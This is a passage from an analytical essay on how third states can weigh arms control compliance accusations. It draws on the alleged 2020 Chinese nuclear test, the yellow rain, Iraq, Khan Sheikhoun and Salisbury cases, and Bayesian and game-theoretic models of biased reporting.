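A third state can still learn from comparing an American report with the reply, which may raise matters that Washington left out. Arms Control Today noted that in 2017 the State Department did not mention Russia's complaints about American drones and target missiles. In 2016 the Russian ministry pointed out that Washington had declared itself satisfied with Turkey's compliance with the Open Skies Treaty, although, according to the ministry, Turkey had closed much of its south-east to observation flights. Other treaty members could check the ministry's claim about the closure against their own flight requests.

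A government may also confirm the facts and dispute only the law. Russia does not deny that it suspended an agreement on disposing of weapons plutonium. It argues that American sanctions and military deployments had changed the circumstances since it signed, and that Washington had switched disposal methods without the Russian consent the agreement required. A foreign lawyer can assess both arguments from the agreement's text.

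The Open Skies dispute was similar. Washington and Moscow agreed that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres, but Russia said the treaty's rules allowed it. In 2020 Russia let a joint American and Estonian mission fly there. Kimball criticized the State Department for omitting this from that year's summary. According to Bugos and Masterson, in its 2021 edition the department acknowledged a flight of 505 kilometres but said Russia had not changed its policy. Because Estonia had taken part, other countries could ask a government besides the two rivals about the flight.

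Both governments also agreed that Russia kept observation aircraft 10 kilometres from its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty requires that distance from the border of a state that has not joined. Russia regards the two territories as independent states, and the United States regards them as parts of Georgia, which had joined. A third state can settle this dispute for itself without intelligence, because it only has to decide whether it recognizes the two territories as states.

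## National claims that outsiders could test

Sometimes an accusing government releases a time, a place or a sample that outsiders can check. Such an accusation claims that something happened, that it was forbidden, and that a particular state did it. Outsiders may be able to confirm one of these claims without learning anything about the others. The latest example is the US accusation that China secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020.

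### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on that date, and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. He said China hid its tests by "decoupling", or exploding a device inside a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty is not in force, but both countries say they observe moratoria on nuclear explosions.

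The State Department briefed the Chinese, Russian and some allied embassies on the main points the same day, diplomats told Liang (*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). The public had only a date, which gave seismologists little to check. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary responsible for arms control, gave more detail at a Washington think tank. He said the explosion occurred at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time, had a magnitude of 2.75, and was recorded by station PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan (transcript, Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw*, 2026).

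Makanchi is a station in the test ban treaty organization's worldwide monitoring network. Countries that have signed the treaty can obtain its recordings, so their seismologists could look up the minute in question and judge the signal for themselves. The compliance report's entries on nuclear testing had never included anything outsiders could check so easily.

Yeaw was less consistent about how sure Washington was. He told the think tank that there was "very little possibility" of the event being anything but an explosion, but in the same session he called it "probable". Six days later, giving the Geneva conference what he described as newly declassified details, he again said "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes (Newsday carried the speech). If the seismic evidence shows only that an explosion was probable, it cannot establish with certainty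 that there was a nuclear test. Either Washington had other evidence or officials were stating the charge more firmly than they could support.

### What the seismometers recorded

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, producing strong compressional waves, which shake the ground back and forth along their path. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. Mine blasts usually leave a different trace from both, because miners fire a series of charges in quick succession. Yeaw said that the Makanchi signal fitted a single explosion, not an earthquake or a mine blast.

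NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found the same signal and agreed with part of this. It reported that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion. But it warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak and the event could still have been natural.

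On 6 February, Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organization, said that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020, and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, when asked specifically about 09:18, CTBTO (2026) reported "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". It said that the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, that these events were far below that level, and that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from this data alone.

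The two statements are compatible, because a tremor too small to classify is not a detected nuclear test. But a government that read only the first would probably have thought the network had recorded nothing. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, an analysis for a Japanese institute, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the organization did not mention the tremors earlier. The most likely reason is that it first answered a question about nuclear tests and then one about a particular minute.

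The location is also in doubt. Yeaw placed the explosion right near Lop Nur, the old Chinese test site. The organization's coordinates put both events more than 100 kilometres from the site, as Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) points out, and about 60 kilometres from each other. If accurate, they would rule out a single explosion at Lop Nur followed by the collapse of its cavity, which is one way to get two jolts in quick succession. However, NORSAR said that only the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan had detected the events, and that it could not fix their position tightly. Makanchi is about 700 kilometres from Lop Nur, so an error of five degrees in the signal's direction would move its apparent source by some 60 kilometres. The coordinates therefore weaken the American account without refuting it.

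A later paper, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026), is more confident than the seismologists. It comes from SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government, and places the source beneath the test site. It says the signature fits neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining explosion, and interprets the second jolt as a collapsing cavity. That interpretation is possible, but it does not explain why the test ban organization's coordinates are so far from Lop Nur or answer NORSAR's warning about earthquakes. SWP still calls the evidence inconclusive, and recommends that Germany seriously consider that China may have broken the norm against testing.

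### Large and muffled, or just small

According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated that the events were equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. They could equally have been very small nuclear explosions or chemical ones. The nuclear analyst Christopher Wright observed in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a few tons of ordinary explosive would produce the same shaking.

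Decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a cavity to muffle it, would make the true explosion larger than its signal implies. The table multiplies a signal equivalent to 10 tons, the figure SWP attributes to the State Department, by published estimates of this muffling. The factors for tunnels come from Kitov (2026), *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, and those for rock and salt come from a 2012 US National Academies report that Liang cites.

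| Setting of the explosion | Muffling factor | True yield behind a 10-ton signal |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | 1 | 10 tons |
| Long cavity, like a tunnel | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tons |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons |
| Cavity in salt, best result on record | 70 | 700 tons |

China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, according to Liang, which would favour the lower decoupling factors. Kitov adds that gas from a blast can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, whereas thick salt seals it in. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by contrast, Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling.

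The Makanchi recording can't be used to test the decoupling claim, because all four explosions would register there as roughly 10 tons. SWP overlooks this when it argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion. It reached that yield by assuming that China had muffled the blast, and the main reason to assume this is the American accusation. Without that assumption, the signal is just as consistent with 10 tons of chemical explosive.

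The evidence for decoupling, if Washington has it, must come from elsewhere. *Science* lists possible sources such as pictures of a containment vessel before its installation, intercepted conversations between Chinese weapons scientists, or radioactive particles that American sampling aircraft collected downwind. US officials have not said whether they have any of these for June 2020, and Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the case relied on anything beyond the seismic readings. Radioactive particles would be the most useful to outsiders, because earthquakes and chemical blasts do not produce them. Osugi noted in March that nobody had announced finding any.

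Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels taken on 26 March 2020 and on 25 June, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They note that this proves little, because the site is large and a deep, muffled blast might leave nothing visible on the surface. They also searched geological databases and found no seismic event at the site on the day of the alleged test.

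Kitov reprocessed the monitoring network's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, which compares new signals with recordings of earlier events from the same area. The method detected 30 weak events across a wide region around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. The organization's reviewed bulletin lists only one event there on those days, which came 80 minutes after the alleged test and was much too strong to be the test. Two thirds of the weak events fell within a nine-hour stretch of the day, and Kitov suspects that most of them came from open-pit mines and other industry. Kitov knew only the date of the alleged test, and so did not examine 09:18 in particular. A computer picked out the events, and an analyst would still have to review them. But the study does show that faint tremors are not unusual in this part of China.

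### What the compliance reports had said

The State Department's 2021 edition covered 2020, the year of the alleged test. According to Bugos and Masterson's summary, the department was concerned that China might be preparing to operate Lop Nur year-round and was not open about its activities there. The edition did not allege a test, and it omitted the 2019 edition's much stronger statement that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018. Neither the 2025 edition nor the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military mentioned a test, as The War Zone pointed out.

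Makanchi picked up the signal in 2020, so new recordings do not explain the change. American analysts may have learned to read the signal better. Rodgers and Bermudez note that the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground between 2021 and 2023 to study how a hidden nuclear test would look, and suggest that the results may have made Washington more certain. Alternatively, the department may have known about the test for years and kept it in the classified annex. A third possibility is that the evidence stayed the same and a new administration was more willing to make the charge. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to that announcement in Geneva immediately before accusing China.

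Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, but each makes the compliance report a weaker source of reassurance. If the charge is true, a foreign ministry that read the 2021 and 2025 editions would not have learned that Washington believed, or would come to believe, that China had exploded a nuclear device. If it is false, the department was right to leave it out, but its own senior officials then made the charge in a speech.

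### China's denial and the data it holds

China immediately denied the charge and maintained its denial. On 11 February, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. On 23 February, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the Geneva conference that China had never done anything that violated the test ban treaty. The order of DiNanno's speech makes the accusation about motive plausible, but the US charge could still be true. In their published replies, Chinese officials did not say what shook the ground at 09:18.

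The lack of a convincing Chinese explanation, which SWP counts against Beijing, is weak evidence because an innocent government may have no explanation for a small earthquake. China's failure to publish its own recordings is more telling. The China Earthquake Administration has a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners, and the Columbia University geophysicist Paul Richards told *Science* that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets". With data from several nearby stations, they could determine the tremor's position and depth and perhaps settle whether it was an earthquake. Yeaw also complained that China had refused to allow foreign seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its test site in Nevada. China may have something to hide, but it has long been secretive about military sites and might well refuse even if it did not.

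Chinese seismologists are unlikely to volunteer the recordings. AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (July 2026) reported that Youlin Chen, an American, had been detained in China for nearly two years and faced trial on spying charges. No public evidence connects the case with June 2020, but it must discourage the kind of exchange Richards wants.

If the test ban treaty were in force, the United States could request an international inspection. Inspectors could look for underground cavities by measuring small changes in gravity and in the ground's electrical resistance. Governments could also ask China for clarification through the organization. Osugi notes that the member states would still make the final judgment on what had happened. The treaty needs nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China, so both governments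 in this dispute have helped keep the best test unavailable.

Later developments have been mostly diplomatic. On 9 March, UNITED24 Media relayed a *Washington Post* report that US intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cited a September *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington had been quietly talking to Beijing about its arsenal while doubting its compliance with the test ban. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connected the experiment with the kind of testing that Washington alleges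 in China. The experiment suggests that American scientists think they can still get better at recognizing such tests, which fits badly with Yeaw's "very little possibility".

Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by October the administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Earlier in the year, Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed visits to the American, Chinese and Russian test sites. A visit might reassure Washington about future activity at Lop Nur, but it would be less useful for checking activity there in 2020, because the published coordinates do not identify which tunnel to open.

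### Yellow rain

In the early 1980s, the United States published physical evidence for a charge of toxin warfare, and other scientists largely discredited it. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that a leaf and stem sample from the region contained trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce. In two 1982 reports, the US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins to its allies in Laos and Vietnam. President Reagan's first compliance report included this among its seven charges.

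The State Department described its samples and laboratory results, so chemists and biologists could test the claim on similar material. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, studied yellow spots from the region with colleagues who specialized in pollen and in bees. They found that the spots were mostly pollen grains without their contents, as if an animal had digested them. They proposed that swarms of wild honeybees had defecated while flying overhead. In 1984, Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand and stood under such a shower.

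Defenders of the charge answered that bee droppings do not explain the trichothecenes. That objection works only if the trichothecene findings were sound, and the positive results came from very few laboratories. Chemists at a US Army laboratory and at Porton Down, the British defence research centre, tested dozens more samples and found none of the toxins. The original samples may have picked up natural mould, or the analysis may have been wrong.

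The laboratory work identified the yellow spots and undermined most of the physical evidence for the charge. It could not rule out that someone had ever attacked Hmong villages with chemicals, and some American analysts still think the refugees' accounts deserve more weight. Washington has never formally withdrawn the accusation. Publishing the details still helped third states, because a charge without samples would have been much harder to discredit.

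### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In a dossier published on 24 September 2002, the British government stated that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents, could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes of an order, and had sought uranium in Africa. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and defectors' accounts to the UN Security Council. Both governments named sites and equipment that someone with access to Iraq could examine.

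UN inspectors had that access from late November 2002 until the eve of the invasion in March 2003. The team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles made 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a small number of empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The team's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the movement of vehicles in one of Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. On 7 March, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. His staff had compared them with genuine letterheads and signatures. He also found no evidence that Iraq had bought its high-strength aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for making rockets.

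These tests refuted particular pieces of evidence, but Blix still could not tell the Security Council that Iraq had no banned weapons, because Iraq had never properly accounted for what it made before 1991. He asked for some more months. The American-led Iraq Survey Group settled the matter in 2004, after searching the occupied country for more than a year. It found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

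Outsiders could not test some of the British claims in the same way. The 45-minute claim did not identify a weapon or a place. An official review led by Lord Butler later said the claim should not have been used without explaining that it was thought to refer to battlefield munitions. Exposing the Niger documents as forgeries did not disprove the British statement on uranium, because the British government said the statement relied on other intelligence. Butler's committee saw that intelligence and judged the statement well founded, but other countries could not see the intelligence.

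### Khan Sheikhoun, 2017

On 4 April 2017, a chemical attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Sheikhoun, a rebel-held Syrian town. On 26 April, France published a short national assessment that explained its reasoning more fully than most governments do. French laboratories had found the nerve agent sarin in samples from the town and in a victim's blood. The samples also contained both a by-product of making sarin and hexamine, a common industrial chemical. France had found the same combination in an unexploded grenade from a 2013 attack on the town of Saraqib, which it said a government helicopter had dropped. It concluded that the sarin came from the Syrian government's production process, and added that only the government had the kind of aircraft that bombed Khan Sheikhoun.

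The French text described laboratory results, so anyone who wanted to check them needed their own samples. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had samples from victims and the scene. It had announced signs of sarin a week before the French assessment appeared, and its fact-finding mission confirmed in June that people had been exposed to sarin or a very similar substance. For safety reasons, the mission did not visit the town and had to rely partly on material collected by others. Russia and Syria used this to attack its findings. The mission's mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

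A second body, a joint panel of the UN and the chemical weapons organization, did have that mandate. It had laboratories compare the Khan Sheikhoun sarin with a precursor from Syria's stockpile, which Syria had given up for destruction in 2014. The laboratories found matching impurities. The panel concluded in October, from this match and from evidence about aircraft and the crater, that the Syrian government had released the sarin. Russia rejected the conclusion and vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. The panel's finding supports the French conclusion more strongly than the hexamine did, because investigators had a known Syrian sample to compare. The panel still did not identify who had given the order.

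### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Eight days later, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that the Porton Down laboratory had identified one of the Novichok nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union, and that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. The British case combined the laboratory result with judgments about Russia's capability, past assassinations and motives.

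Britain invited the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to test the first part. The organization's experts collected their own samples in Salisbury, including blood from the victims, and sent them to independent laboratories. On 12 April, the organization confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and reported that it was highly pure. It published only a summary, but member states received the full report with the chemical's name and structure, so they did not have to rely on Porton Down.

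Russia answered that a Swiss laboratory had found a different, incapacitating agent in the samples. The organization explained that a precursor of that agent was in a control sample it had added to check the laboratories' work. Any member state could then see that Russia's objection failed, and this was possible only because a body other than Britain had managed the samples.

The chemical analysis did not identify the poisoner. Porton Down's chief executive said on 3 April that his scientists had not established where the agent was made, and the international report did not address its origin. The case against Russia became much stronger in September, when British police published the names, photographs and movements of two Russian suspects. Investigative journalists then used leaked Russian records to identify the two men as military intelligence officers. Russia denied any involvement.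 A foreign government checking this later evidence would have needed passport files and flight records more than a laboratory.

### Event, nature and author

Outsiders can usually confirm that an event happened if it leaves a trace and the accuser does not control access to that trace. A single seismic station in Kazakhstan showed that the ground had moved on 22 June 2020, and hospitals in Syria and England received real victims. Hidden possession is harder to check because there may be no event to detect. In Iraq, each empty site made the charge less likely to be true, but inspectors could not prove in four months that there were no banned weapons anywhere in the country.

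Outsiders mainly need samples or access to the site to establish whether an event was a forbidden act. Several laboratories, working independently on properly documented material, identified the poisons used at Khan Sheikhoun and Salisbury, and further samples discredited the yellow rain accusation. No outsider has a sample from the alleged Chinese test, and better analysis of one faint signal may never make up for that.

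Laboratory evidence can point to who carried out an attack only when investigators have something to compare it with. The panel on Syria had part of the Syrian stockpile for comparison because Syria had joined a treaty and surrendered its weapons. In Salisbury, investigators knew exactly what the poison was but still had to find out who had brought it. Attribution is often simpler in arms control disputes. A nuclear explosion at Lop Nur would almost certainly be China's, and nobody doubted that the 9M729 missile was Russia's. In such cases a third state mostly needs help deciding what the accused government did on its own territory, where that government can most easily keep outsiders away.

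## What a reader can infer from an interested party's report

Most foreign governments cannot test an American accusation the way seismologists tested the one about Lop Nur, but they can ask how likely Washington would have been to make it if it were false. An accusation is no evidence of a violation if Washington would have made it whatever Moscow did, but it is considerable evidence if Washington badly wanted to avoid a quarrel and made it anyway. Readers can roughly estimate the difference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

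### The likelihood ratio

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A third state that sees a 10% chance of a violation puts the odds at 1 to 9. When a report arrives, it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that report is if a violation occurred than if it did not:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of the report given a violation ÷ chance of the report given compliance)

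A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the ratio is exactly 1, the reader should leave the odds unchanged, however alarming the report sounds.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cases are violations, and a neutral judge accuses 60% of violators and 5% of compliant states. The judge accuses 60 of the 100 violators and 45 of the 900 compliant states, so 60 of its 105 accusations, or 57%, are correct. Equivalently, an accusation is 12 times as likely against a violator as against a compliant state, so it raises the odds of a violation from 1:9 to 12:9.

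That figure is low because there are nine compliant states for every violator. Even a judge that wrongly accuses only one compliant state in twenty therefore makes many false accusations.

A reader can also learn from silence. The neutral judge stays silent about 40% of violators and 95% of compliant states, a ratio of 0.42, so its silence lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a violation from 10% to 4.5%.

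The table adds two interested judges, a hostile rival that is quick to accuse and a pair of partners that seldom accuse each other because they want to protect their agreement. All the rates are illustrative, not estimates of how Washington, Moscow or Beijing behaves.

| Judge | Accuses violators | Accuses compliant states | Ratio for an accusation | Chance of violation after an accusation | Ratio for silence | Chance of violation after silence |
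|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| Hostile rival | 70% | 35% | 2 | 18% | 0.46 | 4.9% |
| Protective partners | 10% | 2% | 5 | 36% | 0.92 | 9.3% |

The hostile rival catches more violators than the neutral judge does, but its accusations are much weaker evidence because it also accuses about a third of the innocent. A partner's accusation is stronger evidence than the rival's because partners accuse each other reluctantly. The Dutch letter about the 9M729 missile was also a somewhat reluctant accusation, because the Dutch government wanted the INF Treaty to survive. But partners would make an accusation in only 28 of the 1,000 cases.

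Readers who start from different beliefs can interpret the same report correctly and still reach very different estimates. If the hostile rival reports a violation, a country that already saw a 30% chance of one would move to 46%, while a country that began at 10% would move to 18%.

The share of a government's accusations that proved correct depends on how common cheating was at the time as well as on the government's judgment. A reader therefore can't estimate Washington's ratio just from knowing that it was right about the radar near Krasnoyarsk and wrong about Soviet nuclear tests. The reader would also need to know how many violators and how many compliant states Washington did not accuse, and those cases attract much less attention.

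### What silence is worth

In the example, the hostile rival's silence is almost as reassuring as the neutral judge's, because a government that would use any excuse to accuse its rival, but doesn't, has probably found little to complain about.

This reasoning works only if the rival can observe the other side. Suppose there is an even chance that it no longer can, and that when blind it accuses 35% of states whether or not they are cheating. It would then accuse 52.5% of violators overall and still 35% of compliant states. Its silence would lower the chance of a violation to 7.5%, compared with 4.9% if it could always see. If the rival were certainly blind, its silence would leave the chance at the starting 10%. Even a rival with excellent satellites can miss a violation or leave it out of its report, as the State Department's "no issues" entries on the INF Treaty showed.

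If partners that protect each other say nothing about violations, a reader's estimate of the chance of a violation falls only from 10% to 9.3%. Such partners stay silent about nine violators in ten, so silence is likely whether or not there is a violation.

Such partners may keep quiet because each knows an accusation would bring one in return, or because the leaders who signed the agreement would look foolish if it failed. A trade like the one Soviet officials considered over the disputed radars in 1987 can correct a real breach, but outsiders would see only that the complaints had stopped.

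If two parties would tolerate each other's breaches of a limit, their silence could even be slight evidence that both are violating it. Suppose they never accuse each other when both are in breach, but mistakenly accuse a compliant partner 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 100 ÷ 98, which raises the probability of a joint violation from 10% to 10.2%. The increase is trivial, but a reader who took the silence as reassurance would wrongly lower that probability.

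A third state cannot be certain whether a report comes from a rival or a partner. If it considers the two equally likely, the rates in the table imply that silence lowers its estimate from 10% to 7.6%. It could get a better idea of which it is reading by checking whether the parties have recently accused each other when doing so hurt their own interests. Accusations under a different agreement are weaker evidence. For example, the State Department was plainly willing to criticize Moscow over other agreements while it was confirming Russia's compliance with New START, but it could still have been more protective of New START.

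An explicit statement of compliance is better evidence than silence, other things being equal, because a missing entry can have many causes. Officials who write that a rival has complied have at least considered the question, and domestic critics can attack the statement if it is wrong.

### Adding a second source

Suppose that after the hostile rival's accusation another piece of evidence turns up, one that would appear in 60% of violations and 10% of compliant cases, a ratio of 6. Multiplying the rival's ratio of 2 by 6 gives 12, the same as the neutral judge's ratio. The chance of a violation rises from 18% to 57%.

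A reader may multiply the ratios only if the two sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the reader assumes a violation did or did not happen, one source's report does not help to predict the other's. Two good sources will still tend to agree. An ally that endorses every American accusation fails this test. Once the accusation is made, the ally's endorsement is certain whether the charge is true or false, so the ratio for that endorsement is 1 and the reader stays at 18%.

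Even partial dependence makes an ally's endorsement much weaker evidence. If an ally's own analysis would have the ratio of 6 described above, but the ally endorses American accusations without looking half the time, it will endorse 80% of the true charges and 55% of the false ones. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and the endorsement raises the chance of a violation to only 24% instead of 57%. NATO's joint endorsement of the finding on the 9M729 may have been partly dependent in a similar way.

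The same caution applies to technical work. Two institutes that analyse the same recording from the Makanchi seismic station can catch each other's mistakes, but an ambiguity in the signal affects both analyses.

### Reports that cost nothing to slant

The judges' rates so far have been invented. Game theorists try to work out how an interested party would report, given what it wants and what its readers know about it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the sender faces no penalty for misleading and the receiver cannot check the message.

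Suppose the seriousness of a breach runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The reader wants to respond in exact proportion, while the sender wants a response 0.1 stronger. For both, doubling the distance from the response they want more than doubles the loss. If the reader took exact figures at face value, the sender would add 0.1 to each. The reader would learn to subtract it, the sender would add more, and exact figures could not stay credible.

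The sender can credibly use two broad messages, calling breaches below 0.3 "minor" and the rest "serious". The reader responds to each message at the middle of its range, which is 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious". At a breach of exactly 0.3, the sender would like a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by switching labels. It prefers "minor" for smaller breaches and "serious" for larger ones.

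The sender's bias, b, limits how many categories it can use. The maximum is the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. That gives seven categories at a bias of 0.01, three at 0.05 and two at 0.1. At 0.25 or above there is only one, so the message conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel show more generally, under further assumptions, that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. These results describe the best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which readers ignore the message and the sender has no reason to make it informative.

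In the example with a bias of 0.1, "minor" covers a much narrower range than "serious", so a sender known to exaggerate is more precise when it calls something minor. This is similar to the point about a hostile rival's silence.

The model also helps explain when a reader can trust stated degrees of confidence. Suppose the hostile rival makes confident accusations against 40% of violators and 5% of compliant states, and hesitant ones against 30% of each, so that the totals are still 70% and 35%. A confident accusation now has a ratio of 8 and raises the reader's estimate of the probability of a violation from 10% to 47%, while a hesitant one has a ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. But a rival that knows this will be tempted to call every accusation confident, and if it does, an accusation again raises the estimate only to 18%. The State Department's careful grading of its claims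 about Russia's warhead numbers in January 2025 was therefore more believable because the administration had wanted to keep New START and so had less reason to overstate the problem, though it may have had some reason to understate it.

Government compliance reporting departs from the assumptions of Crawford and Sobel's model in three ways. The model has one receiver, whereas the State Department writes for Congress while allies and the accused country also read the report. Exaggerating to impress one audience may embarrass the department in front of another. Foreign readers also have to guess how biased the department is, which the model's receiver already knows. Finally, the model assumes that the sender knows the truth, but American officials counting Russian warheads without inspections did not.

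Misleading people can also carry a penalty. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that people usually communicate through several channels, and that misrepresentation carries a penalty in some of them. He adds such a channel to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that the result approaches pure cheap talk as the penalty shrinks. Officials who slant the public compliance report risk a penalty of this kind because members of Congress can compare the report with the classified annex, as three committee chairmen did in 2019. But the department faced no obvious consequence then, so the penalty may be small.

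### Evidence that readers can check

Economists have a separate theory for senders that can hide evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. The theory's best-known result is that hiding evidence does not work under certain conditions.

Suppose an accuser wants to look as convincing as possible and holds evidence whose strength is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. An accuser with evidence of strength 5 will publish it. Readers then know that anyone still withholding has between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so accusers with 3 or 4 do better by publishing as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an accuser with 2 also publishes. Only an accuser with evidence of strength 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can infer from silence that the evidence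 is the weakest possible. Economists call this process unravelling.

It would be too harsh to treat every bare finding at disclosure level 0 as the weakest possible case, as unravelling would imply if it applied to the compliance report. Unravelling requires that publishing evidence does the sender no harm, but a government may lose a source by publishing. It also requires readers to know that the sender has evidence. If some accusers have none they could publish, others who withhold weak evidence can pass for them, and unravelling stops partway.

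Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, defines what it means for one reader to expect more evidence from a sender than another reader does, and shows that the first reader will be more sceptical of every message exactly when this condition holds. It is therefore reasonable to hold a missing document against a government that must have it, and less so against one that may not have it.

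China's unpublished seismic recordings from June 2020 are an example. Suppose that 80% of innocent governments in China's position would have data that cleared them, and that no guilty government would. If every innocent government with such data published it, a guilty government would be five times as likely as an innocent one to publish nothing. China's failure to publish would then raise a 10% probability of guilt to 36%. But suppose that secrecy kept all but one in ten of the innocent governments with such data from publishing it. Then 92% of innocent governments would publish nothing, a guilty government would be only 1.09 times as likely to do so, and the probability of guilt would rise to just under 11%. These rates are illustrative too. How much the unpublished recordings count against China depends more on whether an innocent China would have released them than on whether it has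 them, which is very likely.

Both governments had military secrets to protect, so a reader had no good reason to hold the missing flight data on the 9M729 against only one of them.

The assumption that evidence cannot be faked also fails for some kinds of material, such as the forged documents about Iraq and Niger. Until somebody has checked it, a published document is closer to a bare assertion than to proof.

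### Reading two biased governments

A third state that reads an American finding and the Russian reply has two biased informants. In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan ask when a second biased expert is worth consulting. In their model, a decision maker hears from two experts in turn, and the second knows what the first advised. Both experts know the facts, and neither is penalized for misleading the decision maker.

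Krishna and Morgan find that consulting two experts rather than one always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. One round of advice still does not reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may. Two experts with extreme views, however, are of no use even when they disagree.

The result fits common sense. A concession is easy to believe when someone who wants to raise the alarm admits that a problem is small, or someone who wants calm admits that it is serious. Russia's admission in late 2017 that the 9M729 existed was stronger evidence than its many denials. The State Department's acknowledgement that Russia had allowed a 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad was similarly easy to believe, because it helped Russia's case and was inconvenient for Washington's.

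Which way a government is biased depends on what it is reporting on. If the question is whether Russia broke a treaty, Washington may lean towards yes and Moscow certainly leans towards no, so both reports are worth reading. But both governments may lean towards yes when asked whether a treaty they value is working well. In that case a second reassuring report adds nothing to the first, and a joint statement is no better than a statement by one of them.

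Unlike Krishna and Morgan's experts, real governments also have different information from each other. Russia knows how far its missile can fly, whereas the United States has to estimate it. In the model, the decision maker knows the experts' biases, and the experts make no deals with each other. But treaty partners are judging each other, so each has something to offer in exchange for the other's silence. The rebuttals that help in the model only work if both sides keep talking, and a government can refuse, as Russia did in 2020 when it called further discussion of nuclear testing counterproductive.

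### Measured bias in the human rights reports

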